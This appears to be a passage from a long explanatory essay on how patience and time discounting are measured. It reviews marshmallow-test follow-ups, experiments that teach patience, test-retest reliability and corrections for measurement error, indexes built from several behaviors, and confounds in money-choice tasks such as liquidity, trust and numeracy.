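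The new results led to opposite headlines. Medical Xpress' *Reanalysis confirms findings of the famous marshmallow* (2019) covers a reply in which the economist Armin Falk and colleagues emphasize that children who waited still did significantly better on a test ten years later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts argues that teaching children to wait without improving their broader abilities would probably have very small effects on later outcomes.

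These positions are compatible. To predict which children will do well, the simple correlation is the one to use, and it shows that the marshmallow test is still predictive, though less so than in earlier studies. The correlation after controls is more relevant to whether training would help, but it is hard to interpret. The ability to concentrate may be part of what enables a four-year-old to wait, and controlling for it would then remove some of the effect of interest.

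Later results are weaker still. Among 702 participants in the same American study, waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with education and −0.17 with body mass index at age 26. After controls, almost none of the links with achievement, health or behavior were significant. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues followed up children from Mischel's own studies in 2020 and found no detectable effect of waiting time on their human capital at about 40. But those children grew up to have an average net worth of $1.8 million, so the result is weak evidence about the general population.

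Broader measures of self-control have predicted later outcomes better. Researchers combined ratings of aggression, hyperactivity, impulsivity, inattention and restlessness for about 1,000 children in New Zealand. According to Golsteyn and colleagues, the combined score was substantially linked to health, wealth and crime up to age 32. But a child can be aggressive or restless without discounting the future steeply, so this is not direct evidence about patience.

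The marshmallow test does not strictly measure a discount rate. Someone who chooses $75 in 61 days decides once, but a child with a marshmallow in front of them has to keep deciding for minutes, and may give in out of hunger or boredom even though they wanted the larger treat from the start. Golsteyn and colleagues therefore argue that the test mixes discounting with self-control, whereas a hypothetical choice between dated sums should involve little self-control. The two kinds of task also gave different results for the trainee truck drivers.

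### Teaching patience

Follow-ups can't show whether making someone more patient would change what they do. Several teams have tried to find out by teaching patience to randomly chosen groups. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention*, pooled 11 such experiments, including their own in Uganda. All of them measured patience afterwards with paid choices. Eight of them show how much the results vary:

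| Participants | Program | Time until test | Effect on patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school children, Turkey | about 16 hours | almost 3 years | large increase |
| Elementary school children, Bangladesh | 14 hours | 3 months | increase in grade 2, none in grades 3 to 5 |
| Secondary school students, Germany | 4.5 hours | 4 to 12 weeks | none, but more consistent choices |
| 15-year-olds, Spain | 10 hours | 3 months | not significant |
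| Criminal young men, Liberia | cognitive behavioral therapy | 1 year | none in paid choices, increase in self-ratings |
| Youth club members (about 24), Uganda | 15 hours | 1 and 5 years | none |
| Shop owners (16 to 82), Uganda | 4 to 6 hours | about 15 months | increase up to age 24, none above |
| Adults (about 37), Tanzania | 21 business lessons | 2 months | increase for women, none for men |

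On average, the programs reduced impatience by 0.056 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The effects seem to be largest for elementary school children, at about 0.18 standard deviations, and can't be distinguished from zero for people in their twenties. They also appear to fade after about 20 months.

The Turkish program, which Sule Alan and Seda Ertac evaluated in 2018, is the most encouraging exception to this fading. It gave children lessons in patience and financial literacy, and they were still making more patient choices almost three years later.

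The role of age is uncertain. Age explained only about a tenth of the variation between the results that chance could not account for. In a 2022 version of the paper, which used nine trials and a somewhat different model, Kaiser and colleagues had found that age explained most of this variation. The Tanzanian women were older than most other participants and still became more patient. The Bangladeshi experiment is better evidence that age matters, because children in different grades received the same lessons.

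### The experiment in Uganda

Kaiser and colleagues studied self-employed people in 108 villages in western Uganda. They randomly selected half of the villages and invited participants there to a one-day personal finance course, which about 70% attended. About 15 months later, interviewers offered everyone four choices, mostly by phone. In one, participants could have 5,400 shillings today, 6,000 shillings in a month, or half of each. The researchers excluded 438 people whose answers contradicted each other, which left 1,217.

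Across all ages, the course had no detectable effect on patience. But among the 209 participants aged 24 or younger, people in the selected villages assigned 14.6 percentage points less of the money to the earlier date, compared with an average of 77% in the control group. Older participants in the selected villages assigned 1.3 points more.

A significant effect in one subgroup of 209 people could be due to chance. But Kaiser and colleagues had a reason to look at age, since they had already found larger effects among young people in other experiments. The effect also didn't depend on the exact cutoff. It was largest for the youngest participants and became indistinguishable from zero once the group included people aged 28 and older. However, the longer program for members of Ugandan youth clubs had no effect on participants of a similar age.

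The share of young participants who reported having any savings was also 10 percentage points higher than the control group's 82%. Kaiser and colleagues describe the amount saved as rising by about 13%, but that is the rise in the average logarithm of savings, so it doesn't mean that young people saved 13% more money. People without savings counted as zero on the log scale, while young savers in the control group averaged about 12.7. Ten more savers per hundred people would therefore raise the average by about 1.3, nearly all of the estimated effect of 1.37. So the course may have led more young people to save, but it doesn't seem to have led savers to put away much more.

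### Did saving rise because patience did?

Kaiser and colleagues think a general increase in patience is the most likely explanation. They checked several other explanations. The course did not improve participants' understanding of interest and inflation, and it did not change their borrowing or income. Trust in the later payment can't explain the result either, since 97% of participants trusted it and leaving out the rest made almost no difference.

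These checks make it more believable that the money choices reflect patience. They don't show that patience caused the saving, because the course also taught saving directly. Participants learned to separate needs from wants, drew up savings plans, and compared places to keep their money, and one of the course's key messages was "Always save for the future". They could have followed this advice without becoming more patient. The advice might also have affected the money choices, if participants had learned that waiting was the approved answer. That seems less likely after 15 months than it would the next day, but the researchers' own survey team collected both the choices and the savings reports in interviews.

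The numbers from the experiment allow a rough check. In the control group, assigning all the money to the earlier date instead of none went with log savings 0.78 lower. The course moved young participants 14.6% of that distance. If it had worked only through patience, and if patience affects saving as much as this correlation suggests, log savings should have risen by

0.146 × 0.78 ≈ 0.11

The estimated increase was 1.37, about 12 times as much. Errors in the patience measure probably make the 0.78 too low, and the 1.37 is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. But if the estimates are roughly right, most of the extra saving came from something other than patience, and the advice about saving is the most obvious explanation.

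A better test would measure behavior that the program doesn't cover. If lessons about money also led people to smoke less or exercise more, a change in patience would be a much more convincing explanation than advice about saving.

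## Measurement error and the many other causes of behavior

Random errors in the patience measure were a weak point of the check on the Ugandan savings course, and they also raise doubts about nearly every correlation so far. A few minutes of money choices may measure patience too poorly to show how much it matters. Chabris and colleagues offer another explanation, that behavior has many other causes, which would hold even if the measure were perfect. Both explanations lead to numerical predictions that the published data are detailed enough to check.

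### How stable people's answers are

Researchers usually estimate a measure's random error by giving the same people the same questions twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the measure's retest reliability. It is 1 if nobody's score changes and about 0 if people answer at random.

Estimates of the test-retest reliability of discounting measures vary widely. Bartels and colleagues repeated their 12 money choices after four and a half months and found a reliability of 0.70. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites similar figures from Kirby of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. Correlations were higher in *Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity*. They were lower in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* and among the 97 phone users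 in *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, who took the Monetary Choice Questionnaire twice. The lowest correlations come from *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, in which Meier and Sprenger used paid choices.

| People and measure | Time between tests | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and obese people, discount factors | two sessions | 0.89 and 0.92 |
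| Kirby's participants, discount rates | 5 weeks | 0.77 |
| Kirby's participants, discount rates | 1 year | 0.71 |
| American survey, 12 money choices | 4.5 months | 0.70 |
| American survey, β and δ from an adaptive task | 4.5 months | 0.63 for each |
| Delay discounting at three time points | each pair of time points | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| Phone users, Monetary Choice Questionnaire | two phases of the study | 0.51 |
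| Boston tax clients, row at which they start to wait | 1 year | 0.43 |
| Boston tax clients, β | 1 year | 0.36 |
| Boston tax clients, δ | 1 year | 0.25 |

The review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes the one-year reliability of money discounting as on par with that of personality traits. That seems generous, since the five personality traits in the survey by Bartels and colleagues had reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 for patience.

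In 2007 and again in 2008, Meier and Sprenger had people at a Boston tax-help center make 22 choices between $50 later and $14 to $49 sooner, and one person in ten received what they had picked in one of those choices. For the group as a whole, the estimated β was 0.71 and the monthly δ was 0.95 in both years. But individuals' choices often changed. Of the 203 people who gave internally consistent answers in both years, only 43% began choosing the later $50 at the same row as the year before, for any given pair of dates.

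Meier and Sprenger also compared the individual choices and found a correlation of 0.46 between the two years, which they consider high by the standards of psychology. But this correlation is weak evidence of how well the task ranks people. More people wait when the sooner amount is $14 than when it is $49, so answers would correlate between years even if everyone had identical preferences. When Meier and Sprenger simulated people who all had the same β and δ, with a modest amount of random error added, the correlation was 0.45. The correlations for β and δ avoid this problem because each person has only one value of each per year.

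The low reliability of δ has a simple explanation. In Meier and Sprenger's calculation, δ depends mostly on the difference between a person's answers about six months and their answers about one month. Subtracting one answer from another removes much of what the two have in common, including real differences between people, but keeps the errors in both. If two scores vary equally, each has reliability R, and they correlate at c, then

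reliability of the difference = (R − c) / (1 − c)

With R = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the difference has a reliability of only 0.4. Enkavi and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 about laboratory tests of self-control such as the Stroop task, which compare a person's performance under two conditions. The difference scores from these tests were unreliable because people differed too little from one another. Meier and Sprenger's β depends mostly on the answers about today and one month from now, which may be why it was more stable than δ.

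### Correcting for random error

Suppose a score is the sum of a true value and a random error. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true value. If the errors in two sessions are unrelated, the two scores have only the true value in common, so the retest correlation estimates reliability.

Random error makes scores more spread out but does not make them more closely related to anything else. It therefore shrinks a correlation by the square root of the reliability of each measure:

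observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Charles Spearman published the reverse calculation in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In the survey by Bartels and colleagues, patience had its strongest correlation, 0.31, with paying the credit card in full. The reliability was 0.70 for patience and 0.86 for the question about the card, so the corrected correlation is

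0.31 / √(0.70 × 0.86) ≈ 0.40

This estimate is slightly too high because the 0.31 comes from each person's average over the two survey waves, which already removes some of the error, whereas 0.70 and 0.86 are the reliabilities of a single wave. If a single wave has reliability R, the average of two waves has a reliability of 2R / (1 + R), which is 0.82 for patience and 0.92 for the card. With these values, the corrected correlation is about 0.36. The single-wave correlations, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, give about the same result when corrected with the single-wave reliabilities. The correction therefore raises the variance explained from about 10% to 13%.

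For most behaviors the correction matters even less. Bartels and colleagues report that it raises the median correlation across all 36 behaviors from 0.07 to 0.10. With the reliabilities for two-wave averages, it would be about 0.08. Random error can't be weakening the correlations much, because people reported most of their behavior quite consistently, with reliabilities of 0.97 for tattoos, 0.96 for body mass index and 0.90 for smoking. Drinking alcohol and age at marriage also had high reliabilities, 0.84 and 0.93, but their correlations with patience were both 0.00, which the correction can't change.

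If people reported their behavior perfectly, the reliability of the money choice task would have to be about 0.05 for random error to shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to 0.07. No study in the table found a reliability close to that low.

The correction is larger for less reliable tasks. In the Danish registers, the correlation between patience and wealth was 0.11. The corrected figure is 0.13 if the Danish task was as reliable as the one in the American survey, and 0.17 if it was only as reliable as the switching rows in Boston. If a task measures δ with a reliability of 0.25, the true correlation is twice the observed one. Findings about δ and β from short price lists are therefore the most likely to understate a link.

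Random error does little to explain why other traits often predicted behavior better than patience did. In the survey by Bartels and colleagues, impulsiveness had a reliability of 0.83 and age had 0.99. A rough correction is to divide each predictor's typical coefficient by the square root of its reliability. This raises patience from 0.059 to 0.071, still below age at 0.090 and impulsiveness at 0.114. In the Web study by Chabris and colleagues, correcting for a reliability of 0.70 would raise the average variance explained by the discount rate from 0.8% to 1.1%, still less than cognitive ability and age explained without any correction.

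### Using duplicate measures

Spearman's formula corrects one correlation at a time. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv introduced a method in 2019 that also works in regressions with control variables. It requires two measurements of patience, X1 and X2, each with its own random error. A researcher who regresses a behavior Y on X1 alone gets a slope that is too small, because some of the variation in X1 is error. The second measurement solves this problem:

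slope = covariance(Y, X2) / covariance(X1, X2)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The error in X2 is unrelated to the behavior, so it adds nothing to the top of the fraction. It is also unrelated to the error in X1, so it adds nothing to the bottom. The fraction therefore gives the slope for true patience. The researcher then swaps X1 and X2 and combines the two estimates to use all the data.

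Errors in control variables can make patience look more important than it is, and the same method can correct them. A researcher who controls for a noisy test of cognitive ability removes only part of ability's influence and may attribute some of the rest to patience. For example, the survey's one-question measure of risk attitude had a reliability of only 0.37, so including it in a regression hardly controls for risk attitude.

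Bartels and colleagues applied the method to their two waves and reported a correlation of 0.29 for paying the card in full, slightly less than the uncorrected 0.31. With the same data, the method should roughly match the result from Spearman's formula, about 0.36, so the published figures may not include the full correction. Either way, the median correlation across the 36 behaviors stays below 0.1.

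### Noise or real change

Suppose someone tested in December chooses $55 today over $75 later, but when retested in April chooses to wait for the $75. They may have answered carelessly on one of those days, or they may have become more patient. Either lowers the retest correlation, and, as Bartels and colleagues acknowledge, corrections for measurement error cannot separate the two.

Even so, correcting for errors in the money choice task would raise its correlations by at most about 20%, which is the correction if the whole gap between 0.70 and 1 is noise. If the whole gap is real change, the task measured each person's patience perfectly on both occasions, and its correlations with what they did at the time need no correction. The right correction also depends on the behavior. Education reflects decisions made over many years, so temporary changes in patience make it harder to predict,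 just as noise does. But whether someone smokes this week may well depend on how patient they are this week.

Bartels and colleagues suggest that the problem may not be serious, because the first wave alone gave similar results. That is weak evidence, since answers from a single wave also contain noise and temporary changes.

Comparing retest correlations over short and long intervals is a better way to separate noise from gradual change. Noise lowers the correlation even over short intervals, while gradual change should lower it further as the months pass. Kirby's correlations fell only from 0.77 at five weeks to 0.71 at a year, and in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* the correlations were no lower for the time points furthest apart. Gradual change therefore seems to be small.

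Changes in people's lives explained little of the change in their answers. Between the two years of Meier and Sprenger's study, income rose or fell by at least 30% for 44% of the people they retested. But demographics, together with the levels of and changes in income, employment, family size and tax refunds, explained at most 8% of the variation in how people's answers shifted. Meier and Sprenger think much of the instability may be error.

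Temporary changes in participants are harder to rule out. In the study of phone users, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire correlated at 0.76 and 0.72 with a new discounting measure from the same phase. Correlations between phases, whether for the same measure or between the two measures, ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 and averaged 0.58. If careless answers to individual questions were the only problem, two measures from the same phase should not agree better than measures from different phases. Something that affected both measures, such as participants' mood or how much cash they had, seems to have changed between phases.

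The Boston data suggest something similar. Meier and Sprenger simulated choices that each had their own random error, and over 99% of the simulated people contradicted themselves somewhere in the price lists. Only 14% of the real participants did. A person's whole list probably shifts toward patience or impatience on a given day, rather than each row having a separate error.

Retesting also misses errors that repeat. A person who is always short of cash may take the immediate money both times, so the task looks reliable even if it is measuring their need for money.

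### A model with many causes

Chabris and colleagues built a simple model to show why discount rates explain so little of any one behavior:

behavior = effect of patience + effects of other general traits + particular circumstances

General traits such as age, sex and attitude to risk affect many behaviors, while particular circumstances affect only one. For smoking, Chabris and colleagues list the local cigarette tax, a partner who hates smoke, an older sibling who could supply cigarettes, a shop that sells to minors, and seeing film stars smoke. Genes also affect how a person responds to nicotine.

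Suppose 100 independent causes affect smoking, and patience accounts for five times as much variation as each of the other 99. Patience would then explain 5 / (5 + 99) of the variation, or about 5%. It would be by far the most important cause but still of little use for predicting who smokes. In the Weight study, the discount rate explained 5.9% of the variation in smoking.

The model's equation comes from a standard theory of choice. Each additional cigarette gives a person a little less pleasure now than the last but does the same harm later, so they smoke until the pleasure of the next one is no greater than its discounted harm. A higher discount rate makes the later harm count for less, so the person smokes more. This effect is proportional to the harm, so patience should matter most for behaviors with large delayed consequences.

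Data from Bartels and colleagues allow a rough test of this implication. People rated each behavior on 23 characteristics, including whether its long-term impact was a reason for doing or avoiding it. The long-term impact ratings correlated at only 0.23 with the strength of each behavior's link to patience, which is not statistically significant with 36 behaviors. They correlated more strongly with the experts' forecasts, at 0.38, so the experts' reasoning may have resembled the model. The ratings are a crude measure of long-term harm, but they give the model little support.

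The example with 100 causes has another limitation. It shows that an important trait can correlate weakly with behavior, but an unimportant trait would too. Researchers can tell these cases apart by adding several behaviors together.

### Adding behaviors together

Meier and Sprenger summarize a similar debate that psychologists had about personality decades earlier. In 1968 Walter Mischel, who also ran the marshmallow experiments, observed that people's behavior in one situation seldom correlates above 0.2 or 0.3 with their behavior in another. Some psychologists took this as evidence against stable traits. Epstein showed in 1979 that correlations become much stronger when researchers combine many behaviors, because circumstances that affect only one of them tend to cancel out.

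For a simple case, take four behaviors that each have a correlation of 0.2 with patience and share no other causes. Patience explains 0.2², or 4%, of each, and particular circumstances explain the other 96%. In the sum of the four, the effects of patience all point the same way. They add up to four times the single effect, and so have 16 times its variance (16 × 0.04). The circumstances are unrelated to one another, so their variance is only four times as large (4 × 0.96). Dividing everything by four gives the share of the variance that patience explains:

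4(0.04) / (4(0.04) + 0.96) = 0.16 / 1.12 ≈ 14%

Adding up four behaviors more than triples the share. With 15 such behaviors, it would be 38%, and with enough of them it would approach 100%.

The result for four behaviors is very close to the 14.6% that Chabris and colleagues found for their index in the Weight study, but partly by luck. Their four correlations averaged 0.22, slightly more than in the example, which raised their result, but the behaviors also had other causes in common, which lowered it.

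A more general formula allows for these other shared causes. Let n be the number of behaviors, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let ρ be the average correlation between them. The covariance of the index with patience is the sum of the single correlations. The variance of the index is n, plus ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different behaviors. Therefore

r of the index = sum of the single r / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

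In the survey by Bartels and colleagues, the correlations between patience and the 15 health behaviors add up to 0.88, and the average correlation between the behaviors is 0.07. The formula gives

0.88 / √(15 + 210 × 0.07) ≈ 0.16

which is what they observed. It also works well for the other two groups:

| Behaviors | Number | Sum of single correlations | Average correlation between behaviors | Predicted r of index | Observed r of index |
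|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 10 | 1.29 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Health | 15 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Personal prudence | 11 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The small discrepancy for financial behaviors probably comes from missing answers, since not everyone has a credit card, a mortgage or a student loan. Sorting behaviors into these groups doesn't seem to matter much. When Bartels and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of behaviors to match the size of each group, the correlations for the actual groups fell within the normal range for the random sets.

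The formula also shows how much of the correlation between the behaviors is due to patience. If patience were their only shared cause, the correlation between two behaviors would be the product of their correlations with patience. In the Weight study, that would be about 0.22 × 0.22, or 0.05. The result for the index implies that the actual average correlation was about 0.13, so patience accounts for roughly two fifths of it.

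The health behaviors in the larger survey, by contrast, have an average correlation with patience of only 0.06, so patience would produce a correlation of only about 0.003 between them. Their actual correlation with each other (ρ) is 0.07, so patience accounts for about a twentieth of what they have in common. Adding hundreds more health behaviors of the same kind would raise the correlation between patience and the index from 0.16 to no more than about 0.22 (the average correlation between patience and a single behavior, divided by √ρ).

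The larger survey deserves more weight, since it had ten times as many people and about four times as many health behaviors. Patience is also correlated with other traits that affect behavior. When Bartels and colleagues controlled for 15 other variables, the link with patience fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for the financial index, from 0.16 to 0.10 for health, and from 0.15 to 0.06 for personal prudence.

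David Cutler and Edward Glaeser proposed in 2005 that weak correlations between behaviors limit how much any shared trait can matter. If two behaviors have a correlation of 0.07, a trait equally correlated with both can have a correlation of at most √0.07, or about 0.26, with each. This assumes that every shared cause pushes both behaviors in the same direction. Chabris and colleagues reject that assumption because it fails in their data, where women exercised less than men but also smoked less. Such opposite effects can hide a shared influence, so a weak correlation between behaviors does not prove that patience is unimportant.

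### When adding behaviors does not help

Combining behaviors into a total strengthens the link with patience only if most of them are related to patience in the same direction. An unrelated behavior adds nothing to the numerator of the formula but increases the denominator. Adding four unrelated behaviors to the four in the simple example would reduce the variance explained from 14% to about 8%.

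Correlations in opposite directions weaken an index even more because they cancel out. This happened in the Web study by Chabris and colleagues, where the discount rate explained 0.9% of the variation in the index, hardly more than the 0.8% it explained in the average single behavior. The discount rate best predicted paying the credit card in full, explaining 5.1% of the variation, but the index combined that behavior with 13 others and so obscured the result.

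A researcher could avoid the cancellation by reversing the scores of behaviors whose correlations have the wrong sign, but doing so after seeing the results would produce a correlation even if the behaviors were unrelated to patience. In a sample of 326 people, the size of the Web study, a behavior unrelated to patience will typically show a correlation of about 0.04, positive or negative. If 14 such behaviors were also unrelated to one another, reversing the negative ones would produce an index with a correlation of about 0.17, almost twice the 0.09 that Chabris and colleagues found. They avoided this problem by using theory to decide the direction of each behavior.

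### How much each explanation accounts for

The reliabilities and corrected correlations give a rough breakdown of why people's answers differed in a single wave of the survey by Bartels and colleagues. For paying the card in full, about 14% of the variation is noise or change between waves, about 11% is due to patience, and about 75% is due to other lasting differences between people and their situations. For a behavior with median reliability and a median link to patience, noise or change accounts for about 24%, patience for less than 1%, and other lasting differences for about 75%.

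Random error is therefore a minor reason for the weak correlations. Removing it would usually raise them by a fifth to two fifths, or somewhat more for brief price lists. The main reason is that behavior has many other causes, as Chabris and colleagues argue. If patience were an important cause masked by particular circumstances, its effect should be clear once those circumstances cancel out. In the Weight study, with 126 people, it was. But in the survey of 1,308 people, patience explained about 7% of the variation in the financial index and 2% to 3% in the indexes of health and personal prudence.

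## What money choices pick up besides patience

Like patience, a constant shortage of cash, distrust of researchers, or trouble with arithmetic can give a person stable scores on a money choice task. A more basic objection is that theories of discounting are about when people consume things, but the task offers money, which people can spend whenever they like. Cohen and colleagues point out that only someone who gave no thought to the future, or had no way to save or borrow, would spend every payment on the day it arrived.

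### Choosing by market interest rates

Suppose someone has a credit card that charges 20% a year and can choose between $55 today and $75 in 61 days. If they want to spend $55 today, they can put it on the card and wait for the $75. After 61 days they will owe about $57, which leaves them $18 better off than if they had taken the $55. Even a very impatient person should therefore choose the $75 and borrow in the meantime, which economists call arbitrage.

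The same reasoning determines the best choice in most of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Multiplying a row's k by 365 gives the simple annual interest a person earns by waiting. The seven rows with a k of 0.001 or more pay at least 36%, which is more than the credit card charges, so everyone should wait. The other two rows pay about 6% and 15%. Someone with savings should still wait and spend the savings in the meantime, but someone with credit card debt should take the cash and pay off debt. The saver would score 0.00016 and the debtor about 0.0006, but these scores would not measure their patience. Patience could determine the choice in these two rows only for a person with neither savings nor debt.

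Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, show that the problem remains even if nobody borrows against the experimental payments. In their example, two people each earn 3 this year and 3 next year, can borrow at zero interest, and get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what they consume. One is perfectly patient (δ = 1) and consumes 3 in each year. The other has a δ of 0.5, so they borrow and consume 4 this year and 2 next year. If c₀ and c₁ are the amounts consumed in the two years, a little extra money this year is worth this many times as much as the same sum next year:

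c₁ / (δ × c₀)

The value of a dollar now divided by the discounted value of a dollar later is 3 / (1 × 3) = 1 for the patient person and 2 / (0.5 × 4) = 1 for the impatient one. The impatient person has already moved so much spending to this year that another dollar now is worth no more to them than a dollar later. The two would therefore give the same answers in a money choice task.

Most participants clearly don't answer this way. The typical k of about 0.006 means turning down any offer that pays less than about 220% a year. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) tested the idea directly in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, under conditions that made arbitrage easy. They recruited students with accounts at the same bank, paid them by electronic transfer, and analyzed the choices of 118. The students divided up to $21 between two dates four weeks apart, at interest rates from 0% to 28.5%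 over that period.

Someone who chose by market rates would take all the money on the early date at 0% interest and all of it on the later date at the highest rates. But only 43% of the choices at 0% put all the money on the early date. At the two highest rates, which amount to more than 1,700% a year, over a fifth of choices did not put all of it on the later date. A third of the students made choices consistent with arbitrage.

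The wording also mattered. Some students decided when to receive money and others decided when to pay it. The possible total earnings were the same, so arbitrage predicts no difference between the groups. But at 0% interest, 75% of the first group took all the money early, while only 14% of the second group made the equivalent choice of postponing the whole payment.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people treat the experiment in isolation from the rest of their finances, which economists call narrow bracketing. People who ignore market rates may be answering according to their patience, which is what the task is meant to measure. But if their answers depend on whether a question is about receiving or paying, there may be no single discount rate to measure. Someone who forgets about their savings account during an experiment may also remember it when they take out a car loan. Andreoni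 and colleagues advise researchers to use money to study financial decisions and effort to study decisions about effort, which gives less reason to expect money choices to predict flossing or exercise.

### Before and after payday

People who can't borrow may take the early money because they need it now. *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) tested whether such a liquidity constraint changes people's answers. The study randomly assigned Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The median person in the before-payday group had 22% less cash and 31% less in the bank, and had spent 20% less in the previous week.

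In the money choice task, 1,060 people divided $500 between an earlier and a later check. When the date of the earlier check moved from four weeks away to today, people surveyed after payday allocated about $5 less to it, and people surveyed before payday allocated about $5 more. The $10.60 difference between the groups is statistically significant but only 2% of the budget. About 30% of the before-payday group didn't start the survey until their money had arrived, so the effect of actually being short of cash is probably closer to $15.

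People surveyed before payday looked more present-biased than those surveyed after it, but the two groups' steady discounting did not differ detectably. When the same people chose between a short survey soon and a longer one later, payday made no difference. The two groups also did equally well on cognitive tests, which counts against the theory that money worries impair thinking. The shift toward immediate money was significant among people without a credit card. It was half as large and not significant among people with one, but the difference between cardholders and non-cardholders could be due to chance. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people wanted the money sooner because they were short of cash, not because they had less self-control.

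Their participants knew that the shortage would end within days. Lasting poverty could affect answers much more, and nobody can randomly assign that.

### Income shocks in Mali and Kenya

Dean and Sautmann followed 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, for three weeks. Each week, the head of the household chose between an amount from 50 to 400 CFA francs that day and 300 francs (about $0.60) a week later. Surveyors also recorded the household's income, spending and any adverse event, such as illness, theft or damage to the house. The researchers compared each household with itself in other weeks, which removed the effect of any lasting differences in patience between households.

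The study measured impatience as the number of francs next week that were worth one franc today, which averaged 4.7. An adverse event raised this number by about 0.28. An extra $100 of income that the household had little control over, such as rent or loan repayments it received, lowered it by 0.41. People were also more patient when their savings had grown, and less patient in weeks when they spent more on food and other necessities. The higher spending seems to reflect urgent needs, because people who spent more after a good week should have been more patient.

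These results show that outside finances modestly affect at least some people's answers. The median household earned $31 a week, so $100 is a very large shock. By a rough calculation from the published figures, typical swings in this kind of income explain at most 1% of the week-to-week variation in a household's answers, and adverse events explain no more. Answers in different weeks still had correlations of 0.67 to 0.72, but some of that stability may come from lasting differences in access to credit, which comparing each household with itself can't detect.

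Dean and Sautmann count five other studies that found a relationship between people's finances and their measured discount rates, and three that did not, including Meier and Sprenger's retest in Boston.

*Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences* (Alem, Loeser and Mahajan, 2024) reports an experiment in Nairobi with much larger shocks. Randomly chosen participants received a cash transfer worth about 12 weeks of income. Over the next six weeks, they were 29% more likely than other participants to choose the later payment. The result contradicts pure narrow bracketing, since people who ignored their finances when choosing would not have changed their answers.

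But the participants did not follow market rates either. The researchers also offered them a savings account that paid interest but allowed no withdrawals until the end of the study, so making a deposit was equivalent to choosing a later payment. Yet 48% of those who deposited money chose earlier payments in the task when waiting would have earned them more than the account did. Of those who chose to wait for a lower return than the account offered, 74% never made a deposit.

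Alem and colleagues suggest that some people consider their finances when answering and others don't. The cash transfer changed the answers of higher-income participants more, which is surprising if being short of cash drives the answers. People who usually chose later payments also saved more, but only among lower-income participants. Since these participants seemed to ignore their finances when answering, the researchers argue that the link with saving reflects patience. This is some of the most direct evidence that money choices predict saving because they measure patience, but it depends on comparing subgroups in one city.

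Losing income may also make people more impatient even when they have no urgent need for cash. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* describes a laboratory study in which all the income came from the experiment, so a liquidity constraint could not explain the increase. If so, higher discount rates among people who have just lost money would partly reflect a real drop in patience.

### Doubts about payment and the value of extra dollars

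Someone may also take the $55 because they doubt that the $75 will ever arrive. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, warn that such doubts can look like present bias. Suppose a person always trusts an immediate payment but thinks any later payment has a 10% chance of never coming, however long the delay. On average, a later reward is then worth

V = 0.9 × δ^D × A

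A person may be sure of receiving an immediate payment but think any delayed payment has a 10% chance of never arriving. Their choices will then fit the beta-delta formula with a β of 0.9, even if they have no present bias. If both payments are in the future, the 0.9 applies to both and doesn't affect the choice. If the doubt instead grows steadily with the delay, it lowers δ and looks like ordinary impatience.

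Careful experimenters can largely avoid the problem of participants doubting that later payments will arrive. In the study by Andreoni and colleagues, 127 of 128 students said they trusted the payments. In Mali, the surveyors visited every week anyway, and the first round of choices involved only future payments, so that people could see the surveyors come back. Between 70% and 76% of the consistent participants then made the same choice between today and next week as between next week and the week after, and the rest divided fairly evenly between more and less patient choices. Researchers who use hypothetical payments can tell people to assume that the money will arrive.

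The curvature of utility can greatly change the average discount rate, but it probably matters less for ranking people. If two people are equally patient, but one values every dollar the same and the other has a γ of 0.5, the second person's uncorrected discount rate will be twice the first's under the simple formula for correcting curvature. Neighboring rows of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire differ by a factor of about 2.5, so this error would move someone by less than one row, while many participants differ by several. Bradford and colleagues also controlled for attitudes to risk, which are related to curvature, and still found that discount rates were linked to smoking, insurance and saving.

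### Numeracy and complexity

A person who doesn't realize that waiting two months for $75 instead of $55 earns a 36% return may turn down an offer they would otherwise accept. In Mali, people who could not read gave inconsistent answers 15.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for those who could. Researchers usually exclude inconsistent answers, but people can also misunderstand a task consistently. Each week, about 14% of the participants in Mali chose the larger amount every time. They count as very patient, but some may have ignored the dates.

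Even people who understand the question may find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, separated this difficulty from patience by removing the delay. They gave 500 people 18 price lists with delayed payments, and the same 18 lists with immediate payments that shrank by 4% a given number of times. For example, $50 in 12 months became $50 shrunk 12 times, which the participant would receive right away. It has a single correct value:

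50 × 0.96^12 ≈ $30.64

Anyone who valued a shrunken payment at more or less than it was worth made a mistake that could cost them money. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but participants had a 20% chance of a bonus based on one of their choices, most of which involved shrunken payments.

People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, the same pattern as hyperbolic discounting. In the problems with real delays, the annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the problems without delays, the equivalent rate fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to the problems without delays, they got a β of 0.85, which most economists would normally read as clear present bias.

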